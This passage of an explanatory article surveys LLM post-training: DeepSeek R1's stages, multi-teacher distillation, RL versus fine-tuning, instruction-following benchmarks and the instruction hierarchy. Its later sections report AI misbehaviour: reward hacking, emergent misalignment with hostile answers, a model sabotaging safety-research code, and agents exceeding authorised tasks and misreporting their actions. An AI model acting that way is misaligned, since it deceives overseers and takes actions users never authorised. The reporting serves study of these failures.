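4. **Reinforcement learning on reasoning and general requests.** This took 1,700 steps, and reward models for helpfulness and safety contributed only in the last 400.

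The table shows scores for R1-Zero and for R1 after each of these steps. IFEval tests whether a model follows exact instructions, GPQA has graduate-level science questions, and Aider tests code editing.

| Test | R1-Zero | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| IFEval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
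| Aider | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| AlpacaEval | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

After the first fine-tuning, R1 followed instructions far better than R1-Zero but was much worse at mathematics. The reinforcement learning in step 2 recovered most of the loss, though the finished R1 still scored lower than R1-Zero on GPQA and on a Chinese maths olympiad, where it scored 78.8 to R1-Zero's 88.1. Skipping fine-tuning therefore did no obvious harm on problems with checkable answers, and DeepSeek brought it back mainly to make the output easier to read.

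The AlpacaEval scores probably exaggerate the improvement. The judge received only the final reply, which puts R1-Zero's bare answers at a disadvantage. Part of the jump in the last step comes from the reward model, which DeepSeek trained on another language model's judgements of which answer was better. The AlpacaEval judge performs a similar task.

DeepSeek estimates that the whole project cost $294,000, not counting the base model, and that R1-Zero accounted for $202,000 of that. R1-Zero served largely as a source of training data for R1, so this recipe used reinforcement learning both before and after the first fine-tuning.

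### From one sequence to many specialists

Tülu 3, released two months before R1, kept closer to the old order. According to Lambert, who led the project, it was trained on about a million instruction examples, then on about a million preference pairs, and finally with RLVR on only about 10,000 prompts. The preference stage made the model much better at chat, and the RLVR stage improved core skills such as mathematics. R1's training shifted most of the effort to reinforcement learning, and others followed. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power rose from 5% in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026, while pretraining's share fell from 67% to 7%.

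Developers using this much reinforcement learning had to find a way to combine skills. Training in mathematics requires an answer checker, training in programming requires a place to run code, and training on one can make the model worse at the other. Many 2026 recipes therefore train a separate specialist for each field, all from the same fine-tuned model, and then combine them, usually through *multi-teacher on-policy distillation* (MOPD). The Chinese company Xiaomi introduced MOPD with MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion parameters.

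In ordinary distillation, a student model trains on text that a teacher wrote. Here the student writes the text and the teachers only assess it. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, describe one training step as follows:

1. The program draws a batch of prompts from all the fields.
2. The student writes an answer to each prompt.
3. The program sends each answer to the specialist for that field. The specialist doesn't write anything. It reads the student's answer and calculates what probability it would have given each token at each position.
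4. An update moves the student's probabilities towards the specialist's.

At position $t$ of an answer with $N$ tokens, let $p_t$ be the student's distribution over the next token and $q_t$ the specialist's. Averaged over the student's own answers, the loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t\,\|\,q_t)\right].$$

This is the KL penalty from RLHF with the specialist in place of the reference model. One way to minimise it is to use the policy gradient, with a separate advantage for each token $y_t$ that the student wrote:

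$$A_t = \ln q_t(y_t) - \ln p_t(y_t).$$

Suppose the student has written "*Avatar* is a" and gives "adventure" a probability of 0.1 and "musical" 0.3, while the specialist gives them 0.39 and 0.01. The advantage is ln 3.9, or about 1.4, if the student writes "adventure", and about −3.4 if it writes "musical". Ordinary fine-tuning on the sentence "*Avatar* is a fantasy TV show" wouldn't indicate which of these two words is better, and a reward for the whole answer wouldn't show which word was wrong.

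Training on the student's own text also prepares it for its own mistakes. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that a student fine-tuned on teachers' answers learns to continue only flawless text, so it gets no guidance about what to do after a mistake. In a long answer, one mistake leads to others. Solar Open 2 learned from twelve specialists of 250 billion parameters each. Each prompt goes to only one specialist, so adding specialists doesn't increase the computation per step.

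### How well the specialists' skills carry over

Ma and colleagues, most of whom work at Xiaomi, compared MOPD with the alternatives on the 30-billion-parameter model Qwen3-30B-A3B. The last column of the table is an average over the three fields, on a scale where 0 is the fine-tuned starting model and 1 is the specialist. The average includes two tests that the table leaves out. On SWE-bench Verified, a test made up of real software bugs, the specialist improved by 15.4 points and MOPD by 14.6, which is 0.95 on this scale.

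| Method | AIME 2026 | IFBench (instructions) | SWE-bench Verified | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 54.5 | 42.7 | 35.8 | 0 |
| Specialist in each field | 63.7 | 78.4 | 51.2 | 1 |
| Reinforcement learning on all fields at once | 63.8 | 75.0 | 48.8 | 0.88 |
| Reinforcement learning on one field after another | 61.9 | 77.1 | 47.8 | 0.78 |
| Fine-tuning on the specialists' answers | 63.4 | 81.0 | 45.8 | 0.82 |
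| Adding up the specialists' parameter changes | 64.0 | 78.2 | 48.8 | 0.86 |
| MOPD | 65.3 | 77.9 | 50.4 | 0.94 |

Training on one field after another did worst of these methods, and the model's mathematics score fell while it was learning to fix bugs. MOPD did best by a modest margin. It needed 25,000 to 30,000 samples per field to match the specialists on instructions and software, compared with 150,000 to 180,000 for joint reinforcement learning. Those figures don't include training the specialists. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a study in which well-tuned fine-tuning on teachers' answers did as well as MOPD, and simply merging parameters achieved most of the improvement.

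MOPD works less well when the specialist teacher learned its skill through fine-tuning. *No Pain, More Gain* (2026) reports this for medicine and tool use, and *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) has a similar case. Distillation raised MiMo-V2-Flash's AIME 2025 score from 89.3 to 94.1, slightly above its teacher's 93.9. On a web research test where the best teacher was a fine-tuned model, the student's score rose only from 42.5 to 45.4, while the teacher scored 51.7. One likely reason is that a fine-tuned teacher learned from text unlike anything the student writes, so the student rarely reaches the situations where the teacher's guidance would help. MiMo-V2-Flash's creative writing score fell from 90.1 to 86.2 even though the teacher was a copy of the student.

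*MOPD-Router* (2026) lists GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 among the models trained this way. The recipes differ a good deal. Lambert reports that Nemotron 3 Ultra went through two rounds of MOPD and that GLM-5 had three stages of reinforcement learning before distillation. Xiaomi points out that a distilled model can be given more specialist training to produce better teachers for the next student. Xiaomi's fine-tuning data also came from specialised models, so it is hard to say which stage comes first.

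### What is left of human preferences

InstructGPT's reward came entirely from a model of human rankings. Published recipes since then use human comparisons much less:

| Model | Order of training | Source of the rewards or preferences |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | rankings by about 40 contractors |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | fine-tuning, DPO, RLVR | comparisons by GPT-4o, then automatic checks |
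| R1 (2025) | fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, twice each | automatic checks, plus reward models in the last 400 steps |
| MiMo-V2-Flash (2026) | fine-tuning, specialists, MOPD | automatic checks, and language models that apply written criteria |

DeepSeek trained R1's helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers that DeepSeek-V3 had judged. V3 compared each pair four times, with the answers in random order, and DeepSeek kept only pairs where V3 clearly preferred one answer and the two were similar in length. Even so, the policy learned to exploit the reward model. In one run, its reward kept rising while its results on programming contests got worse, so DeepSeek limited this reward to 400 steps.

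For MiMo-V2-Flash, Xiaomi had a language model score helpfulness and safety against detailed criteria and reference answers. People still influence such a model, but mostly by writing criteria, choosing tasks and checking samples. None of these developers says what share of the whole process relies on human judgement. Companies with popular chatbots may use more human judgement, as OpenAI did when it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to GPT-4o's reward.

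### What reinforcement learning adds to more fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on a better model's answers can beat reinforcement learning. DeepSeek tried both methods on copies of Qwen2.5-32B. After more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, one copy solved 47.0% of the AIME 2024 problems. Another, fine-tuned on the 800,000 examples from R1's third step, solved 72.6%. This only works if someone has already trained a better model.

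Tianzhe Chu and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods without a stronger teacher in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B some initial fine-tuning, then continued with either more fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. In one task, the model had to combine four playing cards into an expression equal to 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In another task, the model learned to navigate streets with compass directions and was tested with "left" and "right". The table shows accuracy under the changed rules for the text versions of both tasks.

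| Task | Before | More fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Navigation | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |

Without the initial fine-tuning, the model didn't keep to the required output format and reinforcement learning failed. The title's claim about fine-tuning is too general. The drop from 80.8% to 1.3% looks more like the model had learned to always answer in compass directions than like it had lost the ability to navigate. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) supports that reading. Fine-tuned models handled changed instructions much better when their training prompts varied, and adding chains of thought helped them with harder problems.

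In *RL's Razor* (2025), Idan Shenfeld and colleagues at MIT trained models on new tasks with either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, then compared forgetting in models that had reached similar accuracy. The models trained with reinforcement learning had lost less of their performance on unrelated tests. The KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, best predicted how much performance a model lost.

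Reinforcement learning tends to change a model less than fine-tuning does because it strengthens whichever right answers the model already writes. Suppose a model gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and both B and C are right. The closest model that is always right keeps B and C in proportion, at 0.75 and 0.25, and its divergence from the original is ln 2.5, or about 0.92. Reinforcement learning tends towards something like this model. Fine-tuning on data that contains only answer C eventually produces a model that gives C every time, which is also always right but has a divergence of ln 10, or about 2.30.

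Shenfeld and colleagues confirmed this explanation in a small artificial task. They worked out which correct answers would require the least change to the model and fine-tuned on those. The model forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. The advantage therefore comes from the training data, and on-policy distillation should have some of the same advantage because the student trains on its own answers.

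### New abilities or better odds?

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR teaches a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or only makes it more likely to find solutions it could already produce. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University (2025) tested this using *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is right. A problem that a model solves on average once in 50 attempts hardly affects its accuracy on a single try, but 256 attempts will almost certainly include a solution.

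The RLVR models were clearly better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when given dozens or hundreds of attempts. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, with up to 1,024 attempts each, a base model solved every problem its RLVR version solved, plus four more. Yue and colleagues concluded that current RLVR makes a model more reliable but narrows the range of problems it can solve. Distillation from a stronger model did widen that range.

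Aayush Karan and Yilun Du (2025) got similar gains from a base model without further training. Their method, in *Reasoning with Sampling*, draws whole answers with probability proportional to $p(y)^\alpha$, where $p(y)$ is the base model's probability for the answer and $\alpha$ is 4. A low temperature instead sharpens the probabilities one token at a time. Suppose one first token has probability 0.6 and leads to three answers with probability 0.2 each, while another has probability 0.4 and leads to a single answer. At a temperature of 1/4, the model picks the first of these tokens about 84% of the time. Raising the probabilities of whole answers to the fourth power gives the single answer a probability of 0.4⁴/(0.4⁴ + 3 × 0.2⁴), also about 84%. The method therefore favours first steps that lead to a few high-probability answers over those that lead to many low-probability ones.

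Nobody can list all possible answers, so the program repeatedly rewrites parts of an answer and accepts or rejects each change according to the probabilities. On MATH500, this method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 49.6% to 74.8%, compared with 78.5% for GRPO trained on similar problems. On a programming test outside GRPO's training, the method scored 57.3% and GRPO scored 53.7%. The method needed roughly nine times as many tokens per answer, so training takes less computation overall for a model that will answer many questions.

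There are three main replies to Yue and colleagues. Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) object to the measure because a model that guesses a whole number 1,024 times may get it right through faulty reasoning. When they also required correct reasoning, as judged by another model, the RLVR model stayed ahead at every number of attempts on AIME. Yue and colleagues had read some solutions to hard problems and found valid ones, so lucky guesses explain only part of their result.

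Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) argue in *ProRL* that most training runs are too short. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for over 2,000 steps on varied tasks and periodically reset the reference model. The trained model solved some logic puzzles that the starting model had failed on every attempt. R1-Zero's reference model also changed every 400 steps, so training could move the model much further from the base model than a fixed reference would allow.

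Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025) invented operations on strings of letters that a model couldn't have learned in pretraining. They taught a model these operations through fine-tuning, then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined two of them. The model learned to solve problems that combined more than two. Fine-tuning on the same kind of training problems didn't have this effect.

The evidence suggests that short reinforcement learning runs on school and competition maths mostly make existing solutions more likely. DeepSeek says its base model could already produce plausible candidates for reinforcement learning to select. Longer runs can build new combinations of skills the model already has. Whether training creates new solutions or makes existing ones more likely matters less to most users than it may seem, because they would need a way to recognise one right answer among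 1,024. A vote over 64 answers raised GPT-4o's AIME score only from 9.3% to 13.4%.

### Training a model to use its context

Prompting needs no extra training, but a model's earlier training affects how well a prompt works, sometimes for the worse. DeepSeek found that examples in the prompt consistently made R1 perform worse, and advises users to describe the problem and the output format instead. R1's reinforcement learning had rewarded it for solving problems posed without examples.

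Reinforcement learning can also make a model better at using what is in its context. Agents have to do this constantly, since each web page or error message they read is added to their context. Xiaomi trained MiMo-V2-Flash's search specialist on 150,000 questions built from chains of linked facts with the identifying details obscured, so the model has to look up one fact to find the next. The team also gave its coding agent a minimal system prompt that prescribed no way of working, so the model had to discover good practices from the rewards. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) describes a similar approach for Agents-A1, a 35-billion-parameter model from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. The model's training records average 45,000 tokens and include both failed and successful attempts.

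Yulun Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained an agent for this more directly in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*. The agent attempts the same task several times and writes down what it has learned after each attempt. The reward counts later attempts too, so the agent can benefit from an early failure that provides useful information. On two puzzle games and a simulated shopping site, this method beat ordinary reinforcement learning by 11% to 19%. During a task, the agent learns in context, as GPT-3 does from the examples in its prompt, but reinforcement learning has taught it how to do so.

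## Who can direct the model, and how reliably

A finished chatbot takes direction from the developer who trained it, the company that wrote its system prompt, and the user. How much control each has depends on what they can specify, how often the output matches it, how long the effect lasts, and whose instruction takes priority in a conflict.

### Instructions a program can check

IFEval, which Jeffrey Zhou and colleagues at Google published in 2023, tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check without judging the quality of the answer. Each of its 541 prompts combines a writing task with one to three constraints from a list of 25 types, such as a maximum length, a required keyword or a ban on commas. Strict marking checks the answer as it stands, while loose marking also accepts an answer that passes once the program has removed the first or last line or some of the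 font markup, so that a model doesn't fail just because it began with "Sure, here is your summary".

Scores also depend on whether constraints or whole prompts are counted. An answer that satisfies two of a prompt's three constraints scores 67% by the first method and zero by the second. With strict marking, GPT-4 satisfied 83.6% of the constraints in 2023 but got only 76.9% of the prompts entirely right.

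By June 2026, the leaderboard site LLM Stats ranked Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B first on IFEval, with 95.0%. Some of that progress comes from training for the test. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* that developers often generate training data for this skill, in at least one case directly from IFEval's list of constraints. The researchers built a second benchmark, IFBench, with 58 new types of constraint, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. They added these to real user requests to make 300 prompts. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both leading models in early 2025, scored below 50%.

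The table shows how the eight-billion-parameter Tülu 3 performed after each training stage. For the last row, Pyatkin and colleagues started from the DPO model and trained it with reinforcement learning on constraints alone, using IFEval's constraint types and 29 new ones that appear in neither benchmark. AlpacaEval measures general chat quality.

| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
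| Instruction fine-tuning | 72.8 | 20.7 | 12.4 |
| + DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| + RLVR (the released Tülu 3) | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 |
| DPO version + RLVR on constraints | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |

Every stage improved the model's compliance with both familiar and unfamiliar constraints, but even after the special training, its scores on the two were almost 48 points apart. A smaller experiment suggests a reason. When *N* in "at most *N* sentences" ranged from 20 to 40 in training and from 1 to 20 in the test, for example, the model did worse than if it had trained on the test range. It had apparently not learned the constraint as a rule that works for any *N*. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked at least as well as training on the test range itself. Training on requests with five or six constraints also worked better than training on requests with up to three, although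 neither benchmark uses more than three.

Newer models do better on IFBench. The instruction specialist that Ma and colleagues trained for their distillation experiments scored 78.4%. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI says GPT-6.2 is better at following complicated instructions in ChatGPT*, OpenAI says that its latest model, GPT-6.2, followed the instructions in 78.1% of particularly hard prompts on the company's own test, compared with 62.5% for GPT-6. That is a large improvement, but GPT-6.2 still got something wrong on more than one in five of these prompts.

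### Following the rule and neglecting the task

Suppose a user asks for a tiramisu recipe in which no word appears twice. A usable recipe is very hard to write under that rule. Pyatkin and colleagues observed that many models prioritize the recipe, while models trained on constraints tend to prioritize the rule. This happens because the program that determines the reward checks only the rule, so a list of unrelated words can earn full marks. That probably also explains why the AlpacaEval score fell from 33.5 to 21.3 in the table. Pyatkin and colleagues suggest adding a reward model's score so that answer quality counts too.

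*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) includes the task itself among the constraints. Its benchmark, LIFT-Bench, asks for a document on a given topic, usually with an outline, and most of the score depends on the content of each section. In one prompt, a section on the Ice Hockey World Championships has to describe how the event began, use the word "tournament" at least three times and be in German. A program counts the uses of "tournament", and a language model judges the content. Without an outline, every constraint applies to the whole answer. The scores below are weighted shares of the constraints satisfied, so 0.96 doesn't mean that 96% of the documents satisfied every constraint.

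| Model | Constraints on single sections | Constraints on the whole answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The strong models did much worse when constraints applied to the whole answer, even though those tasks had far fewer constraints. This may be partly because a rule that covers a whole document can be broken anywhere in it. But GPT-5 nano, a small and much weaker model, did exactly as well as GPT-5.5 on these tasks, so some of the difficulty may come from the tasks or the marking. The judging model agreed only moderately with human annotators, with an F1 score of 0.73, where 1 would be perfect. Still, a user who needs a rule in only one section has good reason to attach it to that section.

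Goldstein and colleagues also compared their own training data, which rewards content as well as meeting constraints, with the constraints from Pyatkin and colleagues. The older data barely improved scores on LIFT-Bench and often led to reward hacking. The new data improved those scores a lot, which is unsurprising because the same program generated its training tasks and the test. The results on AdvancedIF, a benchmark with criteria written by experts, are more informative. The new data did no harm there, while the older data lowered performance.

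### The text in front of the model and the facts it remembers

Companies often put a document in the prompt and tell the model to answer from it. This works only if the model uses the document even where the document contradicts what the model learned in pretraining. Sachin Goyal and colleagues reported in *Context-Parametric Inversion* (2025) that a model's reliance on the supplied text in such conflicts first rises and then falls during instruction fine-tuning.

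In *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein (2026) studied which texts a model uses and how this changes between training stages. They tested two Llama and two OLMo-2 models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on three datasets. In two of these, the passage contradicts the facts, so the model can give the expected answer only by using the passage. In the third, the model must judge whether a passage supports a claim. They checked whether the model's success depended on features of the passage, such as its length.

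Their measure is the *AUROC*. For length, this is the probability that a randomly chosen passage that the model followed is longer than a randomly chosen one that it ignored. At 0.5, length makes no difference, and at 0.4 the model tends to follow shorter passages.

During instruction fine-tuning, all four models became more likely to follow passages that were short, fluent and similar in wording to the question, but they did not get better at using the passages overall. Wangsajaya and colleagues trained the smallest Llama themselves so they could test it during training, and its accuracy on the two question sets stayed around 80–90%. They conclude that the model learned a shortcut, selecting text by how easy it is to read instead of by its relevance.

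DPO returned the smallest Llama's preferences to roughly their level before fine-tuning, but it strengthened the 8-billion-parameter Llama's preference for passages that resemble the question. Wangsajaya and colleagues attribute this to differences in the two models' preference data. In the larger model's data, the average similarity was 0.192 for chosen texts and 0.161 for rejected ones, a much wider gap than in the smaller model's data, where the averages were 0.158 and 0.150. RLVR mostly preserved DPO's effects.

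The explanation is plausible, but it rests on two datasets and two models of different sizes, and the pattern was less consistent for checking claims. A few garbled texts may also have distorted one of the averages, since the larger model's rejected texts had a mean reading-ease score of −166 on a scale where ordinary prose falls between 0 and 100. Training the same model on a balanced version of the data would be a better test. Meanwhile, a company that wants its chatbot to follow a baggage policy could try writing the policy in short, plain sentences with the words customers use.

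### Training a ranking of instructions

A chat template labels who wrote each part of a conversation, but the labels carry no authority until training gives them some.

In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI ranked the system prompt above the user's messages, and those above text from outside sources such as web pages. They made two kinds of training example. In the first, the instructions are compatible, and the training answer follows all of them. For instance, a request for a 20-line poem in Spanish can be split so that the system prompt asks for a poem and lower-ranked messages supply the length and language. In the second kind, a lower-ranked instruction conflicts with a higher one, and the training answer is what the model would have written if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction.

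Wallace and colleagues used fine-tuning and RLHF to train GPT-3.5 Turbo to resist manipulation. For example, if a film review had made-up examples with reversed labels hidden in it, the correct answer in training was the label the review would get without them. The model became much better at following the system prompt, even under kinds of manipulation absent from the training data, but it also refused some harmless requests.

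Developers have since published documents that set out the ranking. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, and Zvi Mowshowitz compares its latest version with the previous one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. The chain of command is essentially unchanged. Root-level rules rank highest. They come only from the Model Spec itself, and nobody can override them in a conversation. Instructions from OpenAI's system messages come next, followed by those from developers who build on the model and then those from users. Some of the Spec's own principles have only user-level authority, so a user can explicitly switch them off. Guidelines have even less authority, and the context of a conversation can override them. Quoted text and tool outputs have no authority by default.

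Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. It generally gives Anthropic the most trust, followed by "operators" (the companies that deploy Claude) and then users, though this is not a strict hierarchy. Operators can restrict or adjust what Claude does for users, but they can't turn Claude against users. For example, Claude should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, even if the operator wants it to. Claude should treat instructions inside a document that a user shares as information about the document, and need not carry them out.

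Mowshowitz contrasts the Model Spec's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. Rules make it easier for an outsider to check whether a model did what its developer promised. A description of good character may cover more situations nobody thought to list, but people will disagree more often about whether the model lived up to it.

### How often the ranking holds

Neither document guarantees that the model behaves as described. *IHEval* (2025), a benchmark with 3,538 examples from nine tasks, tests models both when instructions at different levels agree and when they conflict. Every model tested did much worse on the conflicts, and the best model with public parameters resolved only 48% of them correctly.

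In *Control Illusion* (2025), Yilin Geng and colleagues tested six models on very simple conflicts, such as a system prompt and a user message that specify incompatible formats. The models often failed to prioritise the system prompt, and they tended to favour certain constraints regardless of which one contained them. Presenting an instruction as coming from an authority or an expert influenced the models more than putting it in the system prompt. That makes sense for models that learned from human writing, where people defer to experts far more often than to system prompts.

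Leading commercial models do better. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the summer of 2025, OpenAI reported that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were slightly better than its own o3 at handling conflicts between system prompts and users. In *IH-Challenge* (2026), OpenAI researchers used reinforcement learning to train GPT-5 mini on conflicting instructions, with responses that a program could grade. The model's average score on 16 tests of whether it follows the ranking of instructions rose from 84.1% to 94.1%.

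A 94% success rate at resolving conflicting instructions is good enough for many purposes, but an agent may meet several conflicts in one job. If the conflicts are independent, it would resolve ten in a row correctly only about 54% of the time. People who want a model to break its rules can also keep trying, and adversarial prompts can still defeat the training. Software outside the model should therefore also enforce important limits, such as which files an agent may delete.

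### How long trained behaviour lasts

The effects of training last beyond a conversation, but further training can undo them. This matters because many companies fine-tune models that a developer has already trained to refuse dangerous requests. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning on a small amount of harmful data could remove much of this tendency to refuse, and that even harmless data could weaken it somewhat. In 2024, Qi and colleagues traced part of the problem to safety training having most of its effect on the first few tokens of an answer. This fits Lin and colleagues' finding that post-training mostly changes words that set the tone or introduce a refusal. Refusals lasted better when the training also taught the model to return to a refusal after starting a harmful answer.

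Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a mathematical account of why trained behaviour fades. They start with the probability $s$ that an answer has some desired property, which could be safety or simply politeness. A fine-tuning step changes $s$ through two forces. The *driving force* comes from the new data and raises $s$ if that data looks more like the model's polite answers than its impolite ones. The *rebound force* comes from the model's existing habits. In the simplest case, it is

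$$F_{\text{rebound}} = -s \sum_i a_i^2 + (1-s) \sum_i b_i^2,$$

where $a_i$ is the probability of next token $i$ among polite answers and $b_i$ is its probability among impolite ones. The sums are large when a few tokens have most of the probability.

Fine-tuning raises the probability of whatever is in the new data and lowers the probability of other outputs, so a habit concentrated in a few stock phrases loses the most. Suppose a model is polite 90% of the time. If its polite answers always open with one of two words and its impolite answers with one of ten, all equally likely within each group, the force is −0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.44, which pulls the model away from politeness. If the polite openings are also spread over ten words, the force is only −0.08.

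The theory predicts that varied training answers should make a behaviour last longer, and that a model will relearn a lost behaviour faster than it first learned it. Huang and colleagues report results consistent with both predictions in experiments on safety and on the sentiment of a model's answers. However, the theory describes small steps of supervised fine-tuning and assumes that one training example's effect on other outputs stays fairly stable. The evidence for this assumption comes from short training runs on base models, so it may not hold for the much longer runs behind commercial chatbots.

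### When a narrow lesson spreads

Further training can also change behaviour that has nothing to do with the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were hostile or harmful, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. On a larger set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. The original GPT-4o gave almost no such answers. Models with public parameters showed the same effect less strongly.

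Two control experiments narrow down the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code had no such effect, so training on code is not enough to cause it. Fine-tuning on the same flawed code also had no such effect when the user had requested the code for teaching a security class, where writing it was no longer deceptive.

This resembles the case of Pat and the bowling ball, in which the base model continued a text to suit the character described. Someone who slips flaws into a beginner's code probably has other bad intentions, and a model that has learned about people from text can make that connection. In 2025, OpenAI researchers found support for this when they saw that activations in GPT-4o associated with a "toxic persona" became stronger after such training. Fine-tuning on a few hundred good answers largely reversed the effect.

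### Using a prompt to limit what training teaches

The classroom control suggests a remedy called *inoculation prompting*. During training, the developer adds a prompt that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then removes it when people use the model. Daniel Tan and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this with training answers all written in Spanish and in capital letters. When they trained with the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English once the prompt was removed.

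This works because the prompt lowers the training loss. Without the prompt, the model might give a Spanish word a probability of 0.01, for a loss of 4.6, and training would change the parameters a lot to reduce it. If the prompt raises that probability to 0.8, the loss is only 0.22, so training would change the parameters much less. Tan and colleagues found that the method also reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code. Nevan Wichers and colleagues (2025) independently tried it in four settings, including code that cheats on its tests, and found that it reduced the unwanted behaviour while mostly preserving the skills they wanted to teach.

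In the largest test, Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks where those cheats worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways. When asked to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. With a system prompt that described the cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated in over 99% of the training tasks, but its misalignment elsewhere was 75–90% lower.

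Inoculation therefore limits how far a bad lesson spreads without removing the lesson. A later prompt that resembles the training prompt may still bring out the behaviour. Fixing the data or the reward is better where developers can do so, and inoculation is most useful for flaws they expect to miss.

### Staying within the scope of a task

Agents need limits on what they do as well as on what they write. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the model tended in OpenAI's own tests to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and it sometimes misreported its actions. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which summarises the Wall Street Journal's report, adds that the model used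 external tools when doing so was unsafe.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra was less likely to give up when a task became difficult, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. A reward for finishing tasks could produce both persistence and unauthorised actions, since a model that stops to ask for permission may finish less often. The model would then complete the user's task but take unwanted actions that the user had not thought to forbid.

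OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. The company says the model's documents and spreadsheets follow the user's directions more closely, Bloomberg reports in *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). According to OpenAI's system card, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. A user who relies on those reports to decide whether to step in therefore has slightly less control than with GPT-6 Astra. Because the comparison is with the earlier released model, it doesn't show how much OpenAI improved on the version it shelved.

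OpenAI doesn't depend on training alone. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published the day after the release, it acknowledges that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research. It trains its most advanced models without live internet access, restricts what they can reach and monitors what they do.

### The stages and the four questions

The table gives the usual answers for each stage. The last row covers prompting again because the same prompt has a different standing once a developer has trained the model.

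| Stage | What can someone specify? | How often does the output comply? | How long does it last? | Whose instruction wins? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting a base model | Whatever they can describe or illustrate in the context window | Varies greatly with wording, order and format | While the text is in the context | No ranking, and later text often outweighs earlier text |
| Instruction fine-tuning | Behaviour that written answers can illustrate | Often for familiar kinds of request, less often for new ones | Until further training weakens it | Whoever chooses the answers sets the defaults, and can teach a ranking |
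| Preference training (RLHF or DPO) | Qualities that people can recognise but not easily define | More often, though the model may learn to please instead, as with sycophancy | Until further training weakens it | The developer's guidelines and the labellers' tastes |
| RLVR | Results that a program can check | Very often on practised constraints, less often on new ones, sometimes at the task's expense | Until further training weakens it | Whoever writes the check |
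| Prompting a finished chatbot | Whatever the developer's rules and the context window allow | Usually for a few clear instructions, less often for many at once | While the text is in the context | Usually the developer, then the deploying company, then the user |
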